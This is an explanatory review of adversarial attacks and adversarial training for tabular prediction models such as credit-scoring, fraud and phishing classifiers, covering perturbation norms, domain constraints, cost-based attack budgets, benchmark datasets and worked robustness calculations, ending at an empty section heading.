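# Adversarial training for tabular prediction models: sensitivity to small feature changes and the cost in clean accuracy

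## Tabular models, small changes and two kinds of accuracy

Tabular prediction models take one row of a table, such as the fields of a loan application or the measurements of an intensive-care patient, and return a category or a probability. Banks, hospitals and security teams use them to score credit, flag fraud and estimate a patient's risk of dying. Many of these models reverse a prediction when a few entries in the row change. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered rows, can reduce that sensitivity, but it sometimes leads the model to make more mistakes on unaltered rows.

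In *PermuteAttack*, Hashemi and Fathi (2020) trained a model to predict loan defaults using the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loans with 20 features each. For one applicant, aged 24, who wanted to borrow 2,214 marks over twelve months, the model predicted a 0.13 probability of default. They then changed the purpose of the loan from domestic appliances to a new car, and the applicant's property from savings or life insurance to "unknown". These two changes raised the probability to 0.59 and switched the prediction from repayment to default. Hashemi and Fathi's search reversed the prediction for all 400 applications they tested, changing 2.35 fields on average.

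The new prediction is not necessarily a mistake. A borrower who buys a car, and whose property the bank cannot establish, may really be a worse risk. In the strict sense, an *adversarial example* is an altered row whose correct label stays the same while the model's prediction becomes wrong. Anyone can check that the correct label of an altered photograph has not changed, but checking this for a loan application takes an expert, who may still be unsure.

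### How the models turn a row into a prediction

In tabular data, each column is a *feature* with its own meaning, unit and type. For example, income is an amount of money, while the purpose of a loan is one entry from a fixed list.

Four families of model are common. A *linear model*, such as logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A *tree ensemble*, such as a random forest or XGBoost, sends the row through many decision trees, each a chain of tests like "is income above 40,000?", and combines their outputs by voting or adding. A *neural network* passes the row through layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A *pretrained tabular model*, such as TabPFN or TabICL, is a neural network that takes a set of labelled rows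 as context and predicts a new row's label without retraining.

The model families respond differently to a small change in a feature. In a linear model, any change moves the score in proportion to the feature's weight. In a tree ensemble, the score stays the same until the feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. A pretrained tabular model also depends on its context rows, so an attacker can also target those rows. The attacks in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) include padding the data with randomly labelled rows.

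Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *Tabular Bench* that random forests and XGBoost, both tree ensembles, often outperform neural networks on tabular data. However, they rate the five neural networks in their own benchmark as performing about as well as XGBoost.

### Measuring the size of a change

A *perturbation* is a change to one or more feature values before the row reaches the model. Features need a common unit before we can call a perturbation small, because a change of 10 is trivial for income but large for age. The usual fix is to *standardise* each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a change of 1 equals one standard deviation in any feature.

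In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) studied 396,030 loans from the American platform Lending Club. The standard deviation is about $61,638 for annual income, 18.02 points for the debt-to-income ratio and 5.13 for the number of open credit accounts. If an applicant overstates income by $18,491, understates the debt ratio by 7.2 points and reports the accounts truthfully, the perturbation in standardised units is (0.3, −0.4, 0). Its size is different under each of three *norms*.

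| Norm | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 2 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0²) | 0.5 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any one feature | 0.4 |

In raw units the L2 norm would be about 18,491 whether or not the debt ratio had moved.

A *perturbation budget*, usually written ε, caps the total change, and the changes it allows depend on the norm used. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaFA* that a limit on L2 or L∞ may still let an attacker alter many features at once, while a limit on L0 lets the attacker change a few features by any amount. An applicant filling in a form with 28 fields could shift every field by a tenth of a standard deviation and stay within an L∞ budget of 0.1, but would have to falsify the whole form. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore built an attack that keeps both the number of changed features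 and the largest standardised change small.

Standardisation can make a large change look small, because outliers inflate the standard deviation. In the Lending Club data, half of the incomes lie between $45,000 and $90,000, but the largest is $8.7 million. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations is $18,491, which a loan officer is unlikely to consider small.

Norms also don't measure what a change means. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The L0 norm of this change is 1, the smallest possible, but a lender would be right to reconsider. A budget therefore needs to be combined with domain constraints, which are the rules a row must obey to be possible.

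### Random noise and chosen changes

Typing errors and faulty sensors also perturb rows, but an attacker picks the direction that does the most harm, which can make the perturbation far more damaging.

The first clear demonstrations of sensitivity to small changes used images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with barely visible changes that made a network misclassify them. On handwritten digits, 51% of images were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but none were after changes about one-sixteenth as large that were chosen to cause errors.

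Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the gap with a linear model. Suppose the model has n features, and each can move by at most ε. The score changes by the sum of each weight times its feature's movement. An attacker raises the score most by moving every feature by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every term is then positive, and the total is ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. Random movements aren't aligned with the weights' signs, so their contributions tend to cancel. In a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s, the aligned change raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

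The same arithmetic suggests that ordinary data errors should do more harm relative to an attack in a table with few features than in an image, at least for models that behave roughly linearly. If the weights are all of similar size and each feature moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically changes by about ε × m × √n. An attack changes the score by √n times as much. That factor is 28 for a digit image of 784 pixels and about 4.5 for a loan application with 20 numerical features.

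### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered rows that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robust accuracy. On Lending Club credit requests, the five ordinarily trained networks that Simonetto and colleagues compared had clean accuracies between 66.4% and 69.5%, but their robust accuracies ranged from 0.0% to 53.6%. The lowest belonged to a network called RLN, which had a clean accuracy of 68.3%.

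Accuracy under the "strongest attack tried" depends heavily on which attacks are tried. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked CatBoost, a tree ensemble, which they used to sort network connections into harmless and hostile types from four features. Clean accuracy on 1,000 rows was 99.3%, and accuracy under three different attacks was 99.3%, 57.3% and 11.3%. The first attack estimates slopes from tiny trial changes, and it probably failed because a tree ensemble's output is flat between thresholds. Running only that attack would have made the model look perfectly robust. Even 11.3% is an upper limit, since a better attack might reduce accuracy further.

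The most damaging attack could swap categories, such as a connection's protocol, as well as adjust numbers. The typical altered row was about one category swap away from the original.

Some papers instead report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacked rows that the model misclassifies. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that this rate equals one minus robust accuracy only if the attacker starts from rows the model originally classified correctly.

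Either kind of accuracy can mislead when one class is rare or matters more than the others. In fraud, phishing and credit, the attacker wants to escape one label, the *critical class*, such as phishing links or rejected loans. *Recall* is the share of critical rows that the model flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged rows that are critical. If 200 of 1,000 links are phishing and a model flags all 1,000, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%.

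| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 200 | 0 |
| Legitimate | 800 | 0 |

Recall is 100%, but precision and accuracy are both 20%. Although the model is useless, its robust accuracy would also be 100% in a study that used only phishing links, because no attacker can evade it.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) catches the problem because it uses all four cells. Write TP and FN for the phishing links flagged and missed, and FP and TN for the legitimate links flagged and passed. Then

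MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

When the right-hand column contains only zeros, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, and the MCC is set to 0 by convention, as it is for any model that always gives the same answer. A model that flagged 150 of the phishing links and 40 legitimate ones would have a lower recall, 75%, but a precision of 79% and an MCC of 0.71, compared with 1 for a perfect model.

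*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen critical row gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen row of the other class. It does not depend on where the cut-off is set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The measures can give different impressions of a single model. The logistic regression that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained reached an AUC of 0.905 and an accuracy of 82.6%. That accuracy is only slightly better than predicting repayment for everyone, since about 80% of the borrowers repaid. The model caught 76% of the defaulters, but 46% of the people it flagged paid their loans back.

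AUC can also hide what kind of harm a perturbation does. A gradient attack, which follows the slope of the model's error, lowered the AUC of that logistic regression to 0.862. Random corruption of the same few fields had a similar effect, with AUCs between 0.855 and 0.864 across three types of model, although the perturbation budgets were not equal because the corruption set numerical fields to their minimum or maximum. But the attack cut the number of predicted defaults from 17,232 to 15,947, as a dishonest applicant would want, while the random corruption raised it.

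### The research on tables

Attacks designed for tables appeared about five years after the first attacks on images. Dyrmishi and colleagues date the earliest to 2018, when researchers tried to evade a network intrusion detector, and the first general method to 2019.

That method came from Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. They imagined a bank customer falsifying a loan application that a human expert might later check. The expert would look more closely at income than at minor fields, so the attack weights each feature's change by the feature's importance and keeps the total small. Against neural networks on four credit datasets, it succeeded for 86% to 97% of the rows, compared with 0% to 59% for the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had devised for images. But Ballet and colleagues treated whole-number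 features as continuous and dropped unordered categories such as the purpose of a loan, so some of the successful attacks may be applications that nobody could submit.

The literature has grown since, but it is scattered. In their systematic review, Dyrmishi and colleagues found 53 studies describing 61 attacks, spread over 46 publication venues. Output rose until 2021 and then levelled off. Of the 61 datasets, 32 each appear in only one study, which makes it hard to compare attacks. Only 21 of the attacks have public code. Most studies (44) made some effort to keep the altered rows possible, but only 28 respected relations between features. The review found no work on the robustness of models that learn from context.

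Only 19 of the 53 studies tested their attack on a defended model, and 15 of those tested only one defence, most often adversarial training. The count needs careful interpretation because the review excluded papers mainly about defences. Still, for most published attacks on tabular models, there is no evidence of how well they work against a defended model.

Most of that hardening works by changing the training data. *Adversarial training* trains the model on perturbed rows, which are regenerated against the current model as it learns. *Interpolation* makes new training rows from existing ones. *Mixup* takes weighted averages of two rows and their labels, while *row CutMix* combines some features of one row with the remaining features of another row of the same class.

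## Setting out which features can change and by how much

Anyone who wants to measure or reduce a model's sensitivity must first write down which changes count. For images, a small budget is usually enough, because a slightly altered picture is still a picture. A slightly altered row may describe something that cannot exist, such as a loan whose monthly instalment does not match its amount. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, therefore allow a perturbation δ of a row x only if

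‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω,

where ε is the perturbation budget under the chosen norm and Ω is the list of domain constraints.

### The four kinds of domain constraint

*Immutability* rules list the features an attacker cannot change, such as an interest rate that the lender sets. *Boundaries* give each feature a minimum and a maximum. *Type* rules restrict a feature to whole numbers, real numbers or the entries of a fixed list. *Feature relationships* limit how features can vary together. For example, the hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the whole address.

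Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, devised a small language for writing rules that altered inputs must satisfy. Each rule compares two expressions built from features, constants and the four arithmetic operations, and rules can be joined with "and" or "or". For example, "if the address contains 'http', it contains a slash" becomes "there is no 'http', or there is at least one slash". An expression can also refer to a feature's original value. This is useful for their data on botnets (networks of hijacked computers), where an attacker can add connections but cannot remove existing ones.

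Some relationships between features come from the real object, and others from the way an organisation prepares its data. Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, a thesis written with the bank BGL BNP Paribas, gives an example that comes from data preparation. A bank may add the lowest and average transaction amounts over some period to each row, and the lowest can never exceed the average. An attacker may not know that these columns exist and could break this rule. If a monitoring system detects the violation, it can quarantine the row before the model's prediction is used.

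Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that a specification with missing rules lets invalid rows through, while badly written rules can exclude changes that an attacker could really make. The first error would make a model look more fragile than it is, and the second would make it look more robust. Of the 53 studies in their review, 38 enforced types, ranges or encodings, but only 13 combined these with both immutability and relationships between features.

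### Turning a rule into a penalty

A gradient attack cannot use a yes-or-no rule directly because the rule provides no gradient to follow. Simonetto and colleagues therefore convert each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and positive when it fails.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with τ a tiny number |
| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| a is on a list | Distance from a to the nearest entry |
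| Rule 1 and rule 2 | Sum of the two penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | Smaller of the two penalties |

If a hostname has 30 characters and the whole address has 25, the penalty is 5. Shortening the hostname to 28 lowers it to 3, so the attack can tell that it is moving the right way. The attack then looks for the perturbation that maximises

model's loss − sum of the penalties.

Simonetto and colleagues tried ignoring the rules during the attack and repairing the row afterwards with a mathematical solver. This produced no successful attack on either of their two neural networks. Either the model classified the repaired row correctly, or the solver found no suitable row within the budget.

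Penalties can also make an attack hard to optimise. The botnet data came with 360 relationships, whose penalties pulled the attack in different and sometimes opposite directions, and the gradient attack failed on every row. A slower search that used the same penalties but no gradients succeeded on every row, so the optimisation caused the failure, not the rules.

Equalities are also hard to satisfy by small steps. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* adds a repair step: when a rule requires a feature to equal an expression, the attack recalculates that feature after each move. On the credit data, repairing at every step lowered the robust accuracy of TabNet, one of the neural networks tested, from 30.4% to 6.3%. On the phishing and intensive-care data it made almost no difference.

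### One loan application

The Lending Club data show how the pieces fit together. Simonetto and colleagues count 47 inputs once each category has its own column. They treat the 19 inputs under the lender's control as immutable, set 94 bounds from the smallest and largest values in the training data, and write 10 relationships. One of these is the standard formula for a loan instalment,

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1),

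where L is the amount, R the interest rate per month and T the number of months.

Suppose an applicant with an income of $60,000 asks for $10,000 over 36 months to buy a car, and the lender charges 1% a month. A simplified specification might look like this.

| Field | Value | Who sets it | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000 | Applicant | Any amount within the bounds |
| Term | 36 months | Applicant | 36 or 60 months |
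| Income | $60,000 | Applicant | Any income within the bounds |
| Purpose | Car | Applicant | Another entry on the list |
| Interest rate | 1% a month | Lender | None |
| Instalment | $332.14 | Lender's formula | Follows amount and term |
| Loan-to-income ratio | 0.167 | Lender's formula | Follows amount and income |

If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000 and changes nothing else, the row is impossible. The correct instalment is now $298.93, so the penalty for that rule is $33.21, and the ratio is also wrong. The repair step sets the instalment to $298.93 and the ratio to 0.15. One decision by the applicant therefore changes three columns, and all three changes count against the perturbation budget.

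Only four of the seven fields are therefore real choices: amount, term, income and purpose. This is still a simplification, because a lender might also charge a different rate for a different application.

### A norm on scaled features

The rules define which rows are possible, but the applicant could still claim any income that appears in the training data, so the budget has to limit the size of the change. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* uses the L2 norm with ε = 0.5 for every dataset.

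How much change an L2 budget allows depends on how the features are scaled. The 2021 framework rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of ε = 0.5 lets an attacker move one feature by half its range, four features by a quarter of their ranges, or 25 features by a tenth. The largest possible distance between two rows is the square root of the number of features, which Simonetto and colleagues put at 6.86 for the credit data and 27.48 for the botnet data. The same budget is therefore about 7% of the maximum for the credit data and 2% for the botnet data.

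The choice of scale greatly affects how far an applicant can misstate income. In the Lending Club data, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of about $30,800 if the unit is the standard deviation, but more than $4 million if the unit is the full range, because the range includes the $8.7 million outlier.

Categorical features have the opposite problem. When each category has its own column of zeros and ones, changing the purpose from "car" to "medical" moves two columns by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. That exceeds the budget, and so does switching the term from 36 to 60 months if those are the only two values. On a 0-to-1 scale with no further adjustment, our applicant could greatly exaggerate their finances but could not change the loan's purpose or term.

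Ben-Tov and colleagues also divide each change by the feature's range. Their attack limits both the L∞ norm, which they interpret as the extent of the attacker's effort on any one feature, and the L0 norm, which they interpret as the variety of efforts required.

Whether a model looks robust can depend on the size of the attack budget, ε. On the phishing data, Simonetto and colleagues attacked a network called STG with four budgets. Its robust accuracy was 81.4% at ε = 0.25, 58.0% at 0.5, 16.1% at 1 and 0.0% at 5. Robust accuracy therefore means very little unless it is reported with the norm, scale and budget.

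### What the change costs the attacker

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) argues that a norm is usually the wrong way to limit changes to tabular data. Norms came from work on images, where a small distance stands in for a change that people can't see. In the paper's example, a fraudulent payment of $200 is made from an Android phone, and it is unclear whether anyone would perceive a change to $201 or a switch to an iPhone. Visibility may not matter either, since a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector has succeeded even if the change was obvious.

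They propose to limit what the change costs the attacker. If c(x, x′) is the cost of turning row x into row x′, the attacker looks for a possible row that changes the prediction, subject to

c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The budget ε is now an amount of money. In the experiments, the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. Unlike a norm, a cost can apply to any type of feature and can be higher for raising a value than for lowering it.

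For a dataset of home-loan applications, Kireev and colleagues assumed these prices.

| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Weekday or hour of application, email field | $0.10 each |
| Declared income | $1 per extra $1 |
| Phone fields | $10 each |
| Car ownership, housing, occupation | $100 each |
| Education, family status, children | $1,000 each |
| External credit score | $10,000 to halve the distance to a perfect score |

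The last price is based on "piggybacking", in which a person with a good credit record shares an account with a buyer for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each $10,000 deal moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs $10,000 × log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)). Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95.

With $100, an applicant could change all five ten-cent fields and all four phone fields for $40.50, and spend the other $59.50 on raising declared income. Changing categories costs much less than inventing a large income, the reverse of what the L2 budget implied.

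The prices are rough. Kireev and colleagues took some from darknet markets and chose others, including the $1,000 and the $10,000, for illustration. The price for changing income seems too high if the lender never checks it, since writing a larger number on a form costs nothing. But a defender does not need exact prices. If the estimates are no higher than the attacker's true costs, a model that withstands an attacker facing the estimated costs also withstands the real one.

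Domain constraints are still needed when changes are limited by cost. Kireev and colleagues require the altered row to be possible, and for simplicity they leave out features that depend on one another. They drop the requirement that the row's correct label stay the same, because they consider an affordable change that gets the attacker the desired decision to be a threat whether or not the correct label changes.

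### What the attacker gains

A single cost budget treats every row alike, although a thief will spend more to steal $2,000 than to steal $15. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the *utility* of an attack as gain minus cost,

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some margin τ. If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as giving each row its own cost budget:

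c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

In the card-fraud data, the fraudster's gain is the payment amount. Changing the device type costs $0.10, changing the email domain $0.20 and obtaining a different type of card $20. With τ = 0, a fraudster would change the device and the email domain for a $15 payment, but would not buy a card. For a $200 payment, all three changes are worthwhile. A uniform budget of $10 would miss the card purchase for the $200 payment, and a uniform budget of $30 would include it for the $15 payment, where it loses money.

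An attacker's gain can be harder to estimate than the attacker's costs. For home loans, Kireev and colleagues set the gain equal to the amount borrowed. That suits a fraudster who never plans to repay, but it greatly overstates the gain for an applicant who exaggerates their income and then repays. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences rely on strong assumptions, because the defender must estimate the attacker's aim, costs and budget, and the value of each success.

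### When people check the inputs

The argument against norms is weaker where staff review the rows. Simonetto and colleagues cite earlier work with a major bank in which human operators could stop an attack by checking manually. An application that fools the model but looks odd to a loan officer may fail, even if it was cheap to produce. In such a system it makes sense to limit how much a row can differ from the original.

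This is a reason to limit visible changes, but not to prefer L2. Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because it was the most established measure, and they note that nobody had tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility against human judgement. A loan officer would surely notice an extra $4 million of income before a different loan purpose. Kireev and colleagues suggest including reviewers in their own approach by estimating the probability of detection and subtracting the expected loss from the gain. This seems the more natural method for a system with human review, provided that someone has data on what reviewers catch.

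### Learning which features move together

Written rules work best when the relationship between features is exact, but many relationships are looser. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) gives the example of income, which should be consistent with a person's age and education, although no formula connects them. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) separates "influencing" features from the "dependent" features they affect, and argues that limiting the size of a perturbation is not enough to keep the two consistent.

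Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, learn these dependencies from the data. Their Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack (LCSA) begins by fitting several *structural causal models*. Each is a graph with arrows between features, and small neural networks predict every feature from those that point to it. The arrows run from cause to effect. For example, an arrow runs from income to tax bracket because a higher income leads to a higher bracket, while changing the recorded bracket does not raise income.

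When the attack changes a feature, it passes the effect along the arrows. The total change to feature j is

δj = νj + average of [fj(altered parents) − fj(original parents)],

where the parents are the features that point to j, fj is the learned prediction, νj is a further change that the attack chooses directly, and the average runs over the fitted models. Suppose the models predict $9,000 of tax at an applicant's true income and $11,000 at the altered one. If the applicant actually paid $8,500, the attack raises the figure by the difference, to $10,500, and so preserves the applicant's departure from the average.

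Besides the usual limit ε, LCSA has a second budget, γ. The fitted models score how unlikely each row is by its negative log-likelihood, and the altered row's score may exceed the original's by at most γ. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues set γ to the median score of the training rows.

They tested the attack on the five TabularBench datasets with five types of neural network. It produced the lowest robust accuracy in 23 of 25 cases under an L2 budget of 0.5, and in 22 of 25 under an L∞ budget of 0.5. The comparison favours LCSA, however, because an attack counted as successful only if it respected γ, which the other attacks were not designed to do.

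The evidence on coherence is more direct. In artificial data where known equations link four features in a chain, LCSA's altered rows departed from the equations by 0.14 on average, compared with 1.59 for CAPGD, the gradient attack from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. But LCSA was the weaker attack, leaving the model with a robust accuracy of 13.9%, against 8.3% for CAPGD. On the real credit data, an anomaly detector trained on ordinary rows flagged 10.3% of LCSA's successful examples and 49.6% of CAPGD's. On the botnet data, however, it flagged 52.9% of LCSA's successful examples.

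The learned arrows can be wrong because the models are trained only on observed data. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deleting 40% of the arrows in another artificial dataset. Robust accuracy rose from 16.7% to 29.5%, so the attack became weaker but still worked. A likelihood budget also keeps an instalment plausible but does not guarantee that it is correct to the cent, so a lender that checks the formula would still need the written rule.

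### The five TabularBench datasets

Researchers need datasets with documented rules, and these are scarce. For the benchmark in *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues looked for public, real-world datasets with two classes and known relationships between features, and found only five that were suitable. The counts here come from the paper's main table, and the last column lists the ordinary class before the critical class.

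| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Constraints | Class balance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Credit scoring | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 80 / 20 |
| URL | Phishing detection | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50 / 50 |
| CTU | Botnet detection | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
| WiDS | Intensive-care survival | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 91.4 / 8.6 |
| Malware | Malware detection | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 45.5 / 54.5 |

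For the credit data, the paper's appendix instead lists 47 inputs and 10 relationships, the figures used in the loan example above. The 28 may be the number of inputs left after removing the 19 immutable ones, or the number of columns before each category gets its own column. The appendix also lists 30 constraints for intensive care instead of 31.

The credit data contain only loans that Lending Club approved. The "rejected" class consists of borrowers who failed to repay, so a model trained on these data gets no examples of applicants the lender turned away.

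Half of the phishing constraints are simple inequalities, such as the one on hostname length, and half are if-then rules. Some features, including a page's rank and whether Google has indexed it, come from outside services, so an attacker cannot change them as easily as the page's address.

In the botnet data, 324 of the 756 features are immutable. The remaining 432 must obey rules such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes.

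The malware data have few constraints, but each one involves most of the 24,222 features. For example, the number of individual functions that a program imports cannot exceed its recorded total, so an attack that adds one import may also have to raise the total.

The intensive-care data fit poorly in a security benchmark, because it is hard to see who would falsify a patient's measurements to make death look less likely. An attack on these rows is better treated as a test of how badly small errors could mislead a hospital that uses the model for triage. A price list or a gain makes little sense for these data, and each instrument's measurement error would be a more useful budget.

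## Measuring how far a few changed features move a prediction

Once a bank or hospital has decided which feature changes to consider, it can calculate how far they could move a prediction. For a linear model, a short formula gives the exact answer. Tree ensembles and neural networks have no formula that simple, so researchers usually search for the most damaging change they can find.

### The exact answer for a linear model

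Suppose a logistic regression predicts loan defaults from four standardised features, with weights of 1.2, −0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. For one applicant the model's total score, or *logit*, is 0.4. The model turns a logit z into a probability using 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives 0.60. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so the applicant must lower the logit by more than 0.4 to avoid a prediction of default.

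| Allowed change | Largest shift in logit | New probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature by up to 0.2 (L∞) | 0.48 | 0.48 | Repayment |
| Straight-line distance of up to 0.2 (L2) | 0.295 | 0.53 | Default |
| First feature only, by up to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Repayment |

Under the L∞ budget, the applicant does best by moving every feature by the full 0.2, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. This lowers the logit by 0.2 × (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.48. It would exceed the L2 budget, because moving all four features by 0.2 covers a distance of 0.4. Under the L2 budget, the applicant does best by moving each feature in proportion to its weight, by −0.163, 0.108, −0.041 and −0.014, which lowers the logit by only 0.295.

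The same reasoning works for any weights w. A perturbation δ changes the logit by w·δ, the sum of each weight times its feature's movement. For an L∞ budget, the shift is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the result that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain attacks on images. For an L2 budget, w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is at most 1, so the shift is at most ε times the length of w. If the budget limits the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker should spend all of it on the feature with the largest weight. All three answers have the form

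largest shift = ε × ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here p is the norm that limits the perturbation, and ‖w‖q is the *dual norm* of the weights. Dividing the applicant's margin of 0.4 by the dual norm gives the budget at which the logit reaches the threshold.

| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of the weights | Value here | Budget that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Sum of absolute weights | 2.4 | 0.167 |
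| L2 | Length, √(sum of squared weights) | 1.476 | 0.271 |
| L1 | Largest absolute weight | 1.2 | 0.333 |

If there are no other constraints, a linear model's robust accuracy can be computed without a search. It is the share of rows whose scores fall on the correct side of the threshold by more than ε‖w‖q.

Domain constraints can only reduce the shift. If the lender controls the first feature, an L∞ budget of 0.2 moves the logit by at most 0.24, and the model still predicts default. If all four features move independently by random amounts between −0.2 and 0.2, the prediction changes about once in 460 tries.

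### When the output is a number

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a house price or the length of a hospital stay, so the natural measure is how much the prediction changes, in its own unit. If the four weights above predicted days in hospital, an L∞ perturbation of 0.2 could change the prediction by up to 0.48 days, or about eleven and a half hours.

The average and largest changes are both worth reporting. A hospital could also choose a tolerance, such as half a day, and count the patients whose predictions can move further than that. This count resembles robust accuracy, but it depends on the tolerance as well as the perturbation budget.

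A change in a prediction can raise or lower its error. If the model already overestimates a stay by one day, an upward shift of 0.48 days raises the error to 1.48 days, while a downward shift of the same size lowers it to 0.52. A test that maximizes error will therefore push the prediction further in the direction of its existing error. A dishonest house seller, by contrast, would want a higher valuation whether or not the current one is accurate.

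### Steps, slopes and joint effects

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit models, does not count gradient attacks on XGBoost as evidence of robustness, because a tree ensemble's output is flat between thresholds. It evaluates tree models with attacks that use only their outputs.

A neural network has useful slopes, but they vary from row to row. The *gradient* lists how fast the output changes as each feature moves. For a very small perturbation, it can be used like the weights in a linear model, so the largest shift is roughly ε times the dual norm of the gradient. This estimate can fail for larger changes. Suppose one part of a network outputs max(0, x − 0.1). At x = 0 its slope is zero, so the estimated shift is zero, but raising x to 0.5 increases the output by 0.4.

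A simple alternative is to vary one feature at a time while holding the others fixed. This sweep finds thresholds that a gradient misses, and its results are easy to plot. However, it can badly underestimate the combined effect of several changes. In the logistic example, moving each feature alone by 0.2 shifts the logit by 0.24, 0.16, 0.06 or 0.02. No single shift is enough to change the prediction, but all four together are.

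For a linear model, we could add up the separate effects of changing each feature, but this does not work when features interact. Suppose a decision tree approves a loan if income is above $40,000 or savings are above $10,000, and an applicant has an income of $41,000 and savings of $10,500. Lowering either figure by $2,000 has no effect, so the separate effects add up to zero, but lowering both leads to a refusal.

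Trying every combination of feature changes is rarely possible. With 28 features and only three options for each (lower, unchanged or higher), there are about 23 trillion combinations.

### Which features matter most to an attacker

A feature's usefulness to an attacker depends on its slope multiplied by how far the attacker can move it, so the most important feature in a model is not always the best one to attack. In the logistic example, moving a feature with a weight of 0.3 by 2 shifts the logit by 0.6, while a feature with a weight of 1.2 is useless to an attacker who cannot change it.

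Some attacks concentrate on influential features. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, the Feature Importance Guided Attack, as an attempt to cause errors while changing as few features as possible. The neural network TabNet makes this kind of attack easier because it computes *attention weights*, which control how much each feature contributes at each stage. An attacker who wants hostile traffic to pass a TabNet intrusion detector could read these weights and alter only the traffic statistics that receive the most attention. The weights are an imperfect guide because a feature can receive a lot of attention even when a small change to it would barely affect the output.

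LowProFool, an attack by Ballet and colleagues, weights each change by its feature's importance, so it favours changes to features that experts consider unimportant and are less likely to check. In the version that He and colleagues describe, the importance scores are the absolute correlations of the numerical features rather than expert ratings.

The logistic example shows the downside of this. Suppose the importance scores equal the absolute weights. The table compares the smallest ordinary L2 change that brings the logit to 0 with the smallest importance-weighted change that does the same.

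| Feature | Weight | Smallest ordinary change | Smallest weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.220 | −0.083 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.055 | −0.333 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.018 | −1.000 |
| L2 length | | 0.27 | 1.06 |

The weighted attack puts most of the change in the features an expert is least likely to check, but its total change is about four times as large as the ordinary attack's. An L2 budget of 0.5 would allow the ordinary change and rule out the weighted one. Changing the prediction with LowProFool is easier if the model relies heavily on features that experts ignore.

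This may help explain why LowProFool did so badly in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, where Simonetto and colleagues ran it against five neural networks on four datasets, with domain constraints and an L2 budget of 0.5. LowProFool produced valid adversarial examples from only three original rows. Ballet and colleagues reported much higher success rates, but they tested without those constraints.

### Projected gradient descent

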